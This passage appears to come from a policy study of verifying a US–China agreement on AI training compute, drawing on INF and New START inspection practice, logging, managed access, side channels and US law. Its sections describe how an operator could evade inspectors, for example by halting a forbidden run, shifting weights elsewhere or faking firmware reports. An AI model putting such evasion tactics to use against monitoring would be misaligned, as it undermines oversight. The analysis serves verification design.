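Both figures also depend heavily on how reliably the examination detects an altered chip. If it does so only half the time, the 95% falls to 78% and the 26% to 14%. The inspectors also have to be at the right site, so even with a perfect examination, the overall chance of catching the operator that altered 1,000 chips is only about 48% a year.

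Inspectors would also need to spread their sample across the site, because an operator might alter whole racks at a time. If the 1,000 altered chips filled 31 of the sample cluster's 3,125 racks, examining all 320 chips in ten racks would have less than a 10% chance of finding any of them, though it would be quicker than examining one chip in each of 300 racks.

### What a host could change before the inspectors arrive

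These odds assume that a breach is still visible when the inspectors walk in, which was reasonable for missiles. Taking warheads off a missile requires a trained crew and heavy equipment, and a crew could not start once the freeze was in force. Moving the missile would mean driving it out of a base that satellites might be watching.

Software can change much faster. When the team leader names the site, the operator can stop a forbidden training run with one command, send the unfinished model to another data center within seconds and start a permitted job on the same chips. The inspectors would find the right number of chips, all doing permitted work, and the operator could resume the forbidden run after they left.

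This would delay the operator very little. Under New START's timetable, inspectors could reach the site up to 24 hours after naming it, then spend an hour in a briefing and 24 hours inspecting. A 29-day run would take about 31 days.

A shorter notice period would not solve the problem. INF's nine hours and the one-hour deadline for the freeze would both still be far longer than the operator needed. Even an inspector stationed at the gate would take several minutes to reach the computer hall.

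The operator could also continue the run at another site. New START allowed each side only one inspection at a time on the other's territory, so once the team had named a site, the host knew that no other site would be inspected for at least a day. The host couldn't move missiles to another base in that time, but an operator could transfer model weights to another cluster. An AI agreement might let inspectors name several clusters at once.

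Visits alone are thus good for checking things that can't change in a few hours, such as the number of chips, the cables between them, the seals on the racks and the building's layout. To learn what the chips have been computing, inspectors would need records made before anyone knew they were coming.

### Records that cover the time between visits

New START used a simple record of this kind for some old American bombers stored at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. The bombers had a protective coating against the weather, which made it inconvenient to open them for every visit. Russian inspectors could put tamper-proof seals on the weapons bays at an initial showing and check the seals on later visits. If they found a broken seal, they could look inside and put on a new one. From an intact seal, they could infer that the bay had stayed closed since the last visit, which they could not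 learn by looking inside.

A data center could protect its logs in a similar way. Every hour, its computers would calculate a fingerprint (the short number described in the section on gate inspections) from the latest log entries and the previous hour's fingerprint. The operator would immediately send it to the other government. These 32-byte fingerprints would add up to only 280 kilobytes a year, and the other government couldn't work out from them what was in the log.

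If the operator later deleted an entry from March, the fingerprint for that hour and all later ones would no longer match, because each depends on the one before. The other government would already have the original fingerprints, so its inspectors would discover the change on their next visit.

This method proves that nobody has rewritten the log, but an operator could have recorded a forbidden run as ordinary service to customers from the start. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the log with measurements the operator didn't control, such as readings from sealed power meters.

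Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a similar combination for regulators overseeing domestic companies. Auditors would receive regular, anonymized reports on how the largest data centers were using their chips. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from Shavit. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the site matched its usage reports. These checks could also work between rival governments, though a state is much better able than a company to fake a chip's responses.

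Good records would raise the chance of detecting a 90-day breach from 12% back to 50%, because a visit at any time in the following year could expose a breach that the log and the meters had captured. The chance would also be 50% for a recorded run that lasted only seven hours. With 20 visits a year, INF's initial quota, inspectors could check the records of all 20 clusters annually.

Inspectors might still find the evidence too late. If each cluster received one visit a year on a random date, they would arrive an average of seven months after a short forbidden run had ended. By then the operator could have copied the model to many other places. Records make it likely that inspectors will eventually catch a cheater, but stopping a run in progress would require live monitoring.

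The operator would also have to keep the records long enough to cover the gap between visits. With ten random visits a year among 20 clusters, any given cluster has a one-in-eight chance of going three years without a visit. The agreement could require the operator to keep all records until inspectors had checked them, or guarantee each site a visit at least every two years. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, since a 100-byte entry for every chip every minute would come to about five terabytes a year for the sample cluster.

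### A sample visit to a training cluster

The illustrative visit described here applies the Type One procedure to the sample cluster of 100,000 accelerators, but uses INF's nine-hour limit for getting the team to the site, because large data centers need good roads and are often fairly close to an airport.

The freeze would start within an hour after the team leader named the cluster. No accelerator, server or storage drive could leave the site, and nobody could move network cables, update firmware or delete files. Technicians would put the failed chips they replaced, normally about 14 a day, in a locked room for the inspectors to see. The operator would also have to save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model at that moment, for every large training job in progress.

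The chips could keep working throughout. Shutting down the whole cluster for two days would cost nearly $10 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour, and New START required inspectors to avoid hampering a base's operations. That treaty also exempted emergency work from the freeze, but the inspecting side could cancel the visit if the host used the exemption. A data center would need a similar rule for events such as a coolant leak. It would also need a version of the rule on absent missiles, allowing the leader to choose another cluster if more than half of the declared chips were switched off or away for repair.

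During the briefing, the operator would declare how many chips were in each rack, what jobs the chips were running and which seals technicians had broken since the last visit. It would also hand over five logs, each of which the inspectors could check against something else.

| Log | What it records | What inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Start, finish, chips used and a fingerprint of the program | Power and network logs |
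| Power | A reading for each rack every minute, from a sealed meter | The electricity supply to the whole site |
| Network | The amount of data entering and leaving | The traffic that the declared jobs should produce |
| Repairs | Serial numbers of chips removed and installed, and of new seals | The racks and the locked store |
| Firmware | Every change to the chips' built-in software | The firmware on the sampled chips |

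The leader would choose 300 racks at random only then, perhaps with a few more that looked suspicious in the logs. Two inspectors would walk through the halls and count the racks, which should total 3,125. The others would check the seal on each chosen rack, open one of its four servers, count the eight chips inside and read their serial numbers. They would then pick one of the eight and examine its board and firmware more closely. Altogether they would read 2,400 serial numbers and examine 300 chips closely.

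Ten people would find this hard to finish in 24 hours. If all ten worked on the racks in pairs, without sleep, each pair would have 24 minutes per rack. With 12-hour shifts, each pair would have 12 minutes, including the time to shut the server down safely. The agreement would probably have to allow a larger team or a second day.

The closer examination is the least certain part of the visit. Someone who altered a chip's firmware could also program the chip to report the original version. The inspectors might need to read the chip's memory with their own equipment, or send a few chips to a laboratory that both sides trusted. New START offers little guidance here, because nobody could reprogram a missile to appear to carry fewer warheads.

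The inspectors could also sample the job log at random. They would choose 300 chip-hours from the past year, each covering one chip for one hour, and ask the operator to show what the chip was doing. For some, the operator might have to rerun part of the job. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 8% of the cluster's yearly capacity at 40% utilization, so a sample of 300 would almost certainly include part of it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.08%, so the same sample would have about a 21% chance of including any of it. The inspectors would need about 3,800 chip-hours to raise that chance to 95%.

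Honest operators would also have discrepancies in their records. Suppose a clerk mistyped the serial number of one in every 200 replacement chips. With 5,000 replacements a year, the cluster would accumulate 25 wrong entries annually, and inspectors who read 2,400 serial numbers would find at least one in nearly half of their visits. Treating each one as evidence of cheating would soon lead to disputes between the two governments over typing errors. It would be better for inspectors to check the rest of the rack containing the mismatched chip, along with other racks the same crew had repaired. New START let the team leader and the escorts agree to extend most visits by up to eight hours, and a similar rule could give inspectors enough time for these checks before the report was written.

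## Protecting secrets during an inspection

In an inspection like that sample visit, ten officials of a rival government would walk through the computer halls, look inside 300 servers and read a year of logs. Giving them more access would make it harder for the host to cheat, but it would also make it easier for them to copy a company's work or plan an attack on the site.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

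The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. They model a deal between a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. The state has to be open enough that the rival would probably catch it cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. But if it is too open, the rival may prefer to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own arms, which sets a maximum. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if

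minimum openness that deters cheating ≤ maximum openness that is safe for the host

If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, there would be no maximum. In the model, the two sides could then always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

In the earlier toy model, a state that would gain three times as much from cheating as it would lose by getting caught is deterred only if the chance of detection is at least 75%. If the host lets inspectors count its chips but not see its logs, and a count alone has a 50% chance of detecting cheating, no deal is possible. A method that raised the chance to 80% without revealing anything else would make a deal possible, even if the two governments trusted each other no more than before.

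In Coe and Vaynman's starkest case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments couldn't tell this obstruction apart from hiding weapons, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed weaknesses in its forces. The great powers' most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman attribute the INF Treaty to a change in how the superpowers saw the trade-off, which they considered severe in the first round of talks and mild in the second.

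Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between verification and secrecy to be worse when the limited item is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same place. A training cluster is large and slow to build, but it holds many other secrets, and its chips are small and can be used for ordinary commercial work or forbidden training. Most clusters belong to companies, which is an advantage because Coe and Vaynman think inspecting civilian firms in an open society is safer than inspecting military sites in a closed one. By that reasoning, China would have more state secrets to protect than the United States, though American companies might have more to lose from theft because their models are stronger.

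Theft is also more serious for AI than it was for missiles, because a government that obtained model weights could use the model the same day, while one that learned the shape of a rival's warhead would still have had to build one.

### How the missile treaties limited what inspectors learned

In arms control, "managed access" means rules on routes, covers, escorts and equipment that let inspectors confirm one fact without learning others. The main rule at Votkinsk was that inspectors could not enter the plant. New START needed more detailed rules because its inspectors had to look directly at the front of an armed missile.

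The host could put a cover over each warhead. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that covers could be hard, soft or a combination of the two. Inspectors could measure a hard cover before the crew put it on, and the base and height of a combined one. They could look at a soft cover but not measure it. Covers were not allowed to prevent an accurate count. The escorts chose where the inspectors stood but had to give them a clear view. Afterwards, the inspectors could check that the crew had not left any warheads elsewhere in the room.

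The front of a missile could also carry objects such as decoys, which did not count toward the limit. To prove that one of these was not nuclear, the host could use a neutron detector. The inspectors first measured the natural neutron background at least 50 meters from the missile. They then watched two readings of the object, taken between seven centimeters and two meters away. If the average of the two was no higher than a threshold calculated from the background, the object counted as non-nuclear. The crew could shield the detector from neutrons given off by the real warheads nearby.

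INF inspectors used their radiation detector only to determine whether a canister held one warhead or three. They took measurements only from outside the canister, and both sides recorded the data, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

Under New START, the host examined all the inspectors' equipment each time they entered the country and could impound anything it thought could do more than the inspection required. The rules for radiation detectors were stricter. The inspecting side had to hand over a set in advance, and the host had 30 days to approve it. The host could partly dismantle the approved detectors, which then stayed in tamper-proof containers at the airport. Before each use, the inspectors checked the containers for signs of tampering and tested a detector against a known neutron source.

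The host supplied the cameras and satellite receivers. Inspectors could not use their phones or other personal electronics at the site. If a base had several separate inspection areas, inspectors could not inspect the roads between them.

### What covers, routes and escorts could protect at a cluster

A training cluster has at least five kinds of secrets, and managed access would protect some much better than others.

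| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | Would covers, routes and escorts be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | By copying a drive or connecting a device to a server | Yes, if inspectors only count chips and the host's technicians handle the hardware |
| Training methods | From code, detailed logs and cabling | Only if inspectors never study these closely |
| Customers' data | From screens, stored messages and network traffic | Yes during a walk through the halls, but not if inspectors have to check what the chips computed |
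| Security weaknesses | From cameras, locks, firmware and cooling equipment | Partly, because inspectors need to see some of this equipment |
| Military use | From job names, customers' names and closed rooms | Only if the military does its computing elsewhere |

In the sample visit, model weights could be exposed during the close examination of 300 chips, because inspectors might bring equipment that reads a chip's memory. Looking at a rack does not reveal the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 300 of them could hold 24 terabytes, or 12 times the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The host could switch off each server first, which would clear that memory and leave only the firmware to read.

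Training methods are harder to protect because they can be very short. An inspector could memorize a better way of training a model and write it down after the visit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors read the training code, which would reveal these methods. The job log in the sample visit would reveal less, since it holds only a fingerprint of each program. But the number of chips a job used and how long it ran would still suggest the size of the company's next model.

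Fixed routes would keep inspectors out of offices and control rooms, but to check 300 randomly chosen racks, they would still have to go through nearly every computer hall. Under New START, the host could take the front of a missile to a separate room as long as inspectors could watch the vehicle that carried it. Technicians could instead curtain off the other racks and bring each chosen server to an inspection room in the same way.

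Covers would be less useful for chips than they were for warheads. Standard Nvidia servers are not secret, although a company might want to cover chips or cooling systems of its own design. An operator that had secretly moved chips to another site might also leave dummies under the covers, whereas a missile base had no reason to cover a fake warhead, because it would have counted toward the limit. Inspectors would therefore need to check that covered chips work, for example by having them complete a short test calculation.

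Keeping military secrets away from inspected sites protects them better than covering them during inspections. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping AI data centers out of military installations, where an inspection might expose unrelated secrets. But that doesn't help when the armed forces rent chips in a commercial cluster. The government would then have to let inspectors see evidence of the military's work or move that work to an exempt site, where a government that wanted to cheat could also hide forbidden training.

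### Planted devices and sabotage

Inspectors might also leave something behind. A thumb-sized device could record data or damage a server months later, and a reader connected to a chip might alter its firmware. Cankaya suggests the host could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. This would reassure the host less if all the inspectors worked for the rival government, so the host would depend mainly on its own escorts.

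It would help to divide the work as New START did, with the host's crew handling the missile while the inspectors watched. In a data center, the host's technicians could open the servers and connect any equipment. The host could also replace every chip that the inspectors had examined closely. The draft treaty's figures for 2025 imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, so replacing 300 chips would cost a little over $9 million. That is a lot for one visit, but only 0.3% of the cost of all the cluster's chips.

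Permanent instruments are a bigger risk than visitors, since a rival government has installed a sealed device, such as a power meter or network tap, in the building. For taps, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes splitting the light in the outgoing cable with a simple piece of glass, so that the host receives a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspecting side. The host can then calculate the same fingerprints itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

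Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors may also include spies who gather information for targeting an attack. Satellites already show where a data center's substation and cooling plant are, but an inspector might learn which pump or circuit breaker, if disabled, would stop the most chips. The host would want to keep inspectors away from that equipment, but they need to search those same areas for undeclared power lines and hidden rooms. One compromise would be to let them examine these areas thoroughly during construction or the baseline inspection, seal the access points, and afterwards check only the seals.

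Baker and colleagues recommend interviewing staff, but interviews would give a rival's officials a chance to recruit informants. An escort in the room would make recruitment harder, though it would also make an engineer who knew about a violation less likely to mention it.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Even with full access to the halls, inspectors could not see what the chips had been computing. A coil around a chip's power cable may be the closest equivalent to the neutron detector, because it measures only current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, software trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals of forbidden training, even when that training was disguised in one of five ways.

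Coarse readings like these can be an advantage when countries are most worried about leaks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting held in May. But the software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, the sample cluster would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips raising alarms together. A current reading also can't show which model was running or what a customer used it for.

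To answer those questions, someone has to examine the data. Like the gateway on the network link, Cankaya's design relies on fingerprints of the cluster's traffic and reruns a random sample of the work. The difference is that the rerun needs no computer that both sides trust. It takes place in a sealed room inside the host's own data center:

1. The inspecting side sends its choice of fingerprints into the room over a one-way link.
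2. The host gives the matching data, and the model that produced it, to three small clusters in the room. The host trusts one of them, the inspecting side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
3. Each cluster reruns the work, compares the result with the fingerprint and checks whether the work was allowed.
4. If all three agree, a short verdict goes to both governments. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

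As with missing chips, about 3,000 random checks would very probably expose an operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records, however large the cluster was.

The design uses three clusters because two rival states would find it extremely hard to trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical makeup of its silicon, without adding any parts. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the sealed room, each government has to trust only its own cluster, and if a cluster produces a false result, that result will not match those from the others.

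The inspecting side's machine handles the host's real model weights and customers' messages, and it might be built to leak them through the timing of its verdicts or tiny variations in the light that carries the verdicts. To prevent this, a relay owned by the host would receive each verdict and send out a clean copy, which the inspecting side could compare with the original.

Some information may still leak. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that shielding, jamming and inspections could limit hidden signals from a cluster to a few kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At one kilobit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to leak, but a page describing a new training method would take 24 seconds. A limit that protects weights very well can therefore do little to protect ideas.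 Cankaya accepts a small leak from the main halls but wants practically none from the sealed room, which might be only three racks and so easier to guard.

A machine rigged to leak secrets could also reveal one bit with each disagreement it caused, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The number of fingerprints would reveal roughly how much traffic the cluster handled. And the host would have to store its customers' messages for as long as inspectors might ask about them, which would give hackers more to steal.

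Researchers have tested some parts of this system. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced models' outputs exactly using software that imitates several types of Nvidia chip. Rounding differences between chips had seemed likely to make such an exact rerun impractical. The method requires the operator to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented another prototype that deals with rounding differences.

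These results make replay much more plausible for answers to users, though the software has not been optimized for speed and Cankaya's example used a model with only four billion parameters. The sealed room is still only a design. Cankaya's June 2026 draft leaves open how to install the rival machines securely and how to power them without creating another path for leaks. The gateway's designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

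### A jointly checked data center

Harack and colleagues instead propose doing the confidential checking at a neutral, jointly guarded data center. Simple monitoring devices in each country's clusters would collect the evidence, and the joint site would run the agreed checks on it. Baker and colleagues propose a smaller version, called trusted clusters, which the two sides would secure together and use to confirm that declared work was reproducible.

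A joint site would be easier to guard than a sealed room at every declared facility. If each country had 20 clusters, the two sides would need 40 such rooms, and a mistake in any of them could expose a company's model. If the joint site were on neutral ground, neither government would control the building.

But the data would have to leave the host's premises. Encryption could protect it on the way, but the computers at the joint site would still need access to the contents. A single break-in could expose both countries' secrets, and the neutral country's own intelligence service might be tempted to try. Even without a break-in, each side would learn the verdicts and the size of the files the other sent. Companies would probably be more willing to send test results or chip records to such a site than the weights of their best model.

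Both governments would also have to trust the same computers, a problem that Cankaya's three clusters are meant to avoid. Nuclear researchers built systems that take readings from a warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. One of them, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect fully, but an AI chip is far too complex to inspect that thoroughly.

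Some accelerators can already encrypt the data they process and prove which program they are running. However, according to the summary of the May workshop, users have to trust the manufacturer, and these features give limited protection against physical attacks and are generally impractical for the largest models. China would have little reason to rely on such a proof from an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one.

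In late 2026 the neutral data center was still a proposal. Baker and colleagues list even the small trusted clusters as not yet built. Cryptographic proofs that a declared model produced a given answer might eventually reduce the need for human access. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes.

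## Making the burdens equal and getting legal access to sites

Inspections by a rival expose some of the host's secrets and disrupt some of its work, so two countries with identical inspection rights can bear very different burdens. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same inspection rights, but the Soviet Union had about four times as many sites to open.

### Equal rights and unequal effects

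The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. The United States also carried out more inspections. By June 1989, American teams had made 245 trips to Soviet and Eastern European sites, while Soviet teams had made 97 to American ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year*. In *Verification*, Soviet foreign ministry officials Kokeyev and Androsov (1990) explained that the West had only a quarter as many facilities. Richter counts more than 400 American inspections and 230 Soviet ones by the end of May 1991.

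The gap between the American and Soviet inspection totals under the INF Treaty came from visits tied to the missiles and their sites. Inspectors checked each site at the start, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that the site had closed, so the side that declared more hosted more visits. Short-notice visits had an equal quota, and each side had made 60 of them by May 1991. Excluding those, the Americans had made at least 340 inspections and the Soviets about 170.

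The equal quota placed a heavier burden on the side with fewer sites. Twenty visits a year could cover about 15% of the 130 Soviet sites but 65% of the 31 American ones. The United States accepted this, perhaps because it expected to learn more from each visit.

Some rights belonged to both sides but were useful to only one. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the garage roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles and display the missiles to satellites. The host had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in the open until 12 hours after the request. The United States made six requests in the first year. The Soviet Union had no reason to make any, because the Americans had no mobile missiles of that kind.

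The two sides also disagreed about who should disarm first. Kokeyev and Androsov recall that Soviet negotiators wanted both sides to cut by the same percentage at each stage. The Americans wanted the side with more warheads to come down to the other's level first, so only the Soviet Union would have destroyed missiles initially. Under the compromise, which Richter calls "reciprocity of results", both started at once and the Soviet Union destroyed more.

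If a US–China agreement required cuts in computing power, the United States would have more to cut, as the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the US lead, so Washington might favor that rule, which it rejected in 1987, and Beijing might favor the one the United States proposed.

The negotiators included the Magna plant to make portal monitoring look equal, although no American plant was assembling a missile that looked like a banned one, as Votkinsk was. Harahan's history gives conflicting accounts of who chose Magna: *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that the United States designated the plant "for reasons of reciprocity", while *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* says the Soviet Union chose it. Kokeyev and Androsov list three other American missile plants that received neither resident monitors nor short-notice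 visits.

The treaty also linked the two monitoring posts. If the Soviet Union went 12 months in a row without assembling look-alike missiles, at any time after the treaty's second year, both sides would lose the right to monitor a plant until assembly resumed. An AI agreement could link a Chinese post at an American training campus to an American post at a Chinese one in the same way, so that neither government could close the post on its own soil and keep the one abroad.

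### Why Washington dropped "any time and place"

INF inspectors could visit only listed sites, but the United States had originally asked for much more access. Its March 1987 proposal would have placed about 200 Soviet inspectors at six to 14 American facilities, with a similar American presence in the Soviet Union. Each side could also have inspected any other site it suspected of hiding missiles. The host could not have refused without violating the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987). One version under consideration allowed only two hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*.

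American officials disagreed about what this would mean at home. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, argued that the United States would gain more than it lost because Soviet society was so closed. Secretary of State George Shultz was more cautious, remarking that verification was easy to talk about, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter."

The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the idea. In April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Shultz an inspection system that went further than the United States was prepared to go, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which has published records of the talks.

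The United States withdrew the demand in late August. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy had insisted on keeping surprise inspectors away from places where they might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. Officials also cited the Soviets' agreement in July to give up the missiles worldwide, since a secret force would be harder to maintain once all the related factories and depots had closed (*U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, Los Angeles Times).

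Time magazine reported that some hard-liners had seen the original demand as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told the magazine that nobody had thought seriously about the effect of Soviet inspections on American facilities. Conservatives were angry about the retreat, and James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new arrangements would not guarantee Soviet compliance. He was right, but the old demand would have guaranteed little more, because, as Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, inspectors could open many secret doors without ever being sure they had found all the weapons.

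President Reagan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* to the Senate described the short-notice visits as a way to check Soviet compliance while protecting other sensitive American and allied facilities.

American negotiators would probably face the same choice over AI. They would want the right to inspect suspicious Chinese buildings missing from the list, but Chinese inspectors would then have the same right in the United States, where the National Security Agency and the nuclear weapons laboratories run large computers. The intelligence agencies would have at least as much reason to object as they did in 1987.

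A weaker right might survive their objections. Each side could question, say, three unlisted buildings a year. The host could keep inspectors out, but it would have to show in some other way that the building did not hold a large cluster, for example by letting them measure its electricity supply from outside the fence. This would clear an ordinary warehouse but not a secret military computing center, so the governments would still have to decide how to treat buildings that use a lot of power for reasons the host won't discuss.

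### Three ways to divide the visits

INF and New START gave each side the same number of short-notice visits. Equal numbers may be harder to agree on when one country has several times as much computing power as the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States declares 6 million accelerators at 30 sites, with 600,000 at each of six sites and 100,000 at each of the other 24. China declares 1 million, with 100,000 at each of ten sites. The table assumes that inspectors visit the largest sites first and visit no site more than once a year.

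| Rule | Visits to US sites | Visits to Chinese sites | US accelerators at visited sites | Chinese accelerators at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits (ten each) | 10 | 10 | 67% | 100% |
| Visits in proportion to sites (one for every two) | 15 | 5 | 75% | 50% |
| Equal coverage (half of each side's accelerators) | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |

An equal number of visits would favor the United States, because inspectors would see every Chinese site each year but only 10 of the 30 American sites. The rule is simple, though, and both governments would host the same number of foreign teams.

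Allotting inspections in proportion to each country's number of sites would favor China, whose inspectors would make three times as many visits as American inspectors. They would also see more advanced technology if American companies were still ahead. The rule would give each country a reason to declare several neighboring buildings as one site, since it would then host fewer inspections.

Equal coverage would favor the United States again, because half of its accelerators are in just five places. Equal percentages would also leave 3 million American accelerators at unvisited sites, compared with 500,000 Chinese ones. If the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, as Scher and colleagues believe, China would get much less reassurance than the United States. Inspectors who always chose the largest sites would never see the smaller American ones, so some visits would have to go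 to sites picked at random.

The parties could instead aim for an equal chance of detecting a breach of the same size. Suppose each side wants a 95% chance of detecting that 10,000 of the other's accelerators are missing. If inspectors sample at random from each country's full list, the Americans would need to check about 300 chips in China, where 10,000 is 1% of the total, and the Chinese would need to check about 1,800 in the United States, where it is 0.17%. This is arguably the fairest standard, since a hidden training run of a given size is equally dangerous in either country. But it would require six times as much checking in the United States, which Congress might find hard to accept.

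INF's mix of equal and unequal inspections may be the easiest to win support for. If the United States declared 30 sites and China 10, and each country received ten surprise visits a year plus one routine visit to every declared site, the United States would host 40 inspections and China 20. Both would have the same rights, and the United States would host more inspections because it had more sites. China would have to accept that each of its sites was three times as likely to receive a surprise visit, but the United States accepted a similar disadvantage in 1987.

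### Winning over the owner of a private site

Both governments would also have to secure access to the sites for inspectors. Private companies own most large American clusters, as the Hercules Corporation owned the plant at Magna. According to Harahan's history, a small team from the On-Site Inspection Agency worked with Hercules for months before the Soviets arrived. The team helped organize the building of the fence, and all employees and senior managers were trained in the treaty and in security precautions. Lajoie, the agency's director, praised the company's "cooperation" after a difficult start. He also promised that American escorts would always accompany the inspectors, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

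Soviet inspectors made short-notice visits to a General Dynamics plant in San Diego that had made launchers for banned cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* describes three of them. The company had four hours' warning. The first call came at 3:30 a.m. on 3 July 1988, and the Soviets landed three hours later. Each inspection involved about 100 people, including escorts and company staff. General Dynamics fed them and housed them in trailers and a tent in a parking lot, and the Pentagon later reimbursed the company.

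Production continued during two of the three visits. If the company declined to open a box, an American took two photographs of it for the inspection report.

Hercules and General Dynamics both built weapons for the US government, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. AI companies depend less on the government, so it would probably have to offer them more than reimbursement or make cooperation a legal condition of running a large cluster. Data center operators can quickly change what their chips are doing, so they should get less warning than General Dynamics did and learn about an inspection only when the freeze starts.

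### What American law would require

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and its warrant requirement protects commercial buildings as well as homes. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections. A treaty can't override the Constitution. Koplow concluded in *Arms Control Inspection* (1988) that some of the inspections then under discussion would need a warrant and that others could not take place at all.

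The question became urgent with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private chemical plants to international inspectors. Inspectors make routine visits to declared plants, and any member state can also request a "challenge inspection" of any location in another member state, declared or not. Critics argued that these inspections were unconstitutional, as in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional*.

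Congress dealt with the problem in a 1998 law that now forms part of *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* in the US Code. It sets out the following procedure:

1. The government asks the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason".
2. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing. It has to show that the plant is one that must report data under the convention, and that inspectors chose it by the agreed procedures.
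3. If they refuse a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.
4. Anyone who then willfully blocks an authorized inspection is breaking the law.

The government can ask for a warrant without the owner present. The law also denies inspectors access to pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the convention requires it. Inspectors may not send samples to a foreign laboratory.

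The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) explains why the easier kind of warrant is enough to inspect declared plants. Chemical plants already operate under many environmental and safety rules, so their owners expect inspections and have a weaker claim to privacy. That reasoning may not apply to an undeclared building. If the government lacks probable cause there, it cannot carry out the inspection. The United States still complies with the convention in that case, because the convention allows each country to take its constitutional obligations into account.

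Congress could follow much of this model for AI, but it would first have to create the regulation that the argument relies on, because AI developers face far fewer federal rules than chemical manufacturers. A law that required companies to register every large cluster and accept inspections would put owners on notice. Owners could also be asked for written consent when they register, because nine hours is very little time to find a judge after an owner refuses. Courts might still question whether such consent was voluntary, and whether a data center's owner could give it on behalf of customers whose data was stored there.

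Legal access to undeclared clusters would be harder to get. American officials might believe a Chinese accusation but lack enough evidence for a warrant. Beijing could then see a judge's refusal to issue one as an excuse, particularly if no Chinese court would ever stop an American inspection.

Two parts of the chemical weapons law would fit AI badly. The first protects research data. Inspectors at a chemical plant can usually check what they need without seeing such data, but the research runs at a training cluster may be what the agreement limits. The second lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A president could make that claim about almost any frontier AI cluster, and China would surely want the same exception. The agreement could cap the number of refusals each year or require the host to offer inspectors other evidence.

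Companies would also want to know who pays if an inspector steals a trade secret. Carnahan's *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991) examined this question for the chemical convention while diplomats were still drafting it. The draft barred inspectors from taking the most sensitive information, such as plant blueprints, off the premises, but Carnahan doubted that rules alone would work. An international organization can fire a dishonest inspector or withhold pay, but the inspector might gain much more from industrial espionage than they would lose. Inspectors usually have immunity from prosecution, so Carnahan suggested that the organization adopt a clear policy of waiving it when a country presents credible evidence of spying. However, this could make honest inspectors timid if they feared false accusations.

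INF had a similar provision for waiving immunity. In a two-party agreement, however, the government that sent the inspector would decide whether to waive it, and that government might have ordered the theft. The host could expel an inspector but would rarely be able to try one.

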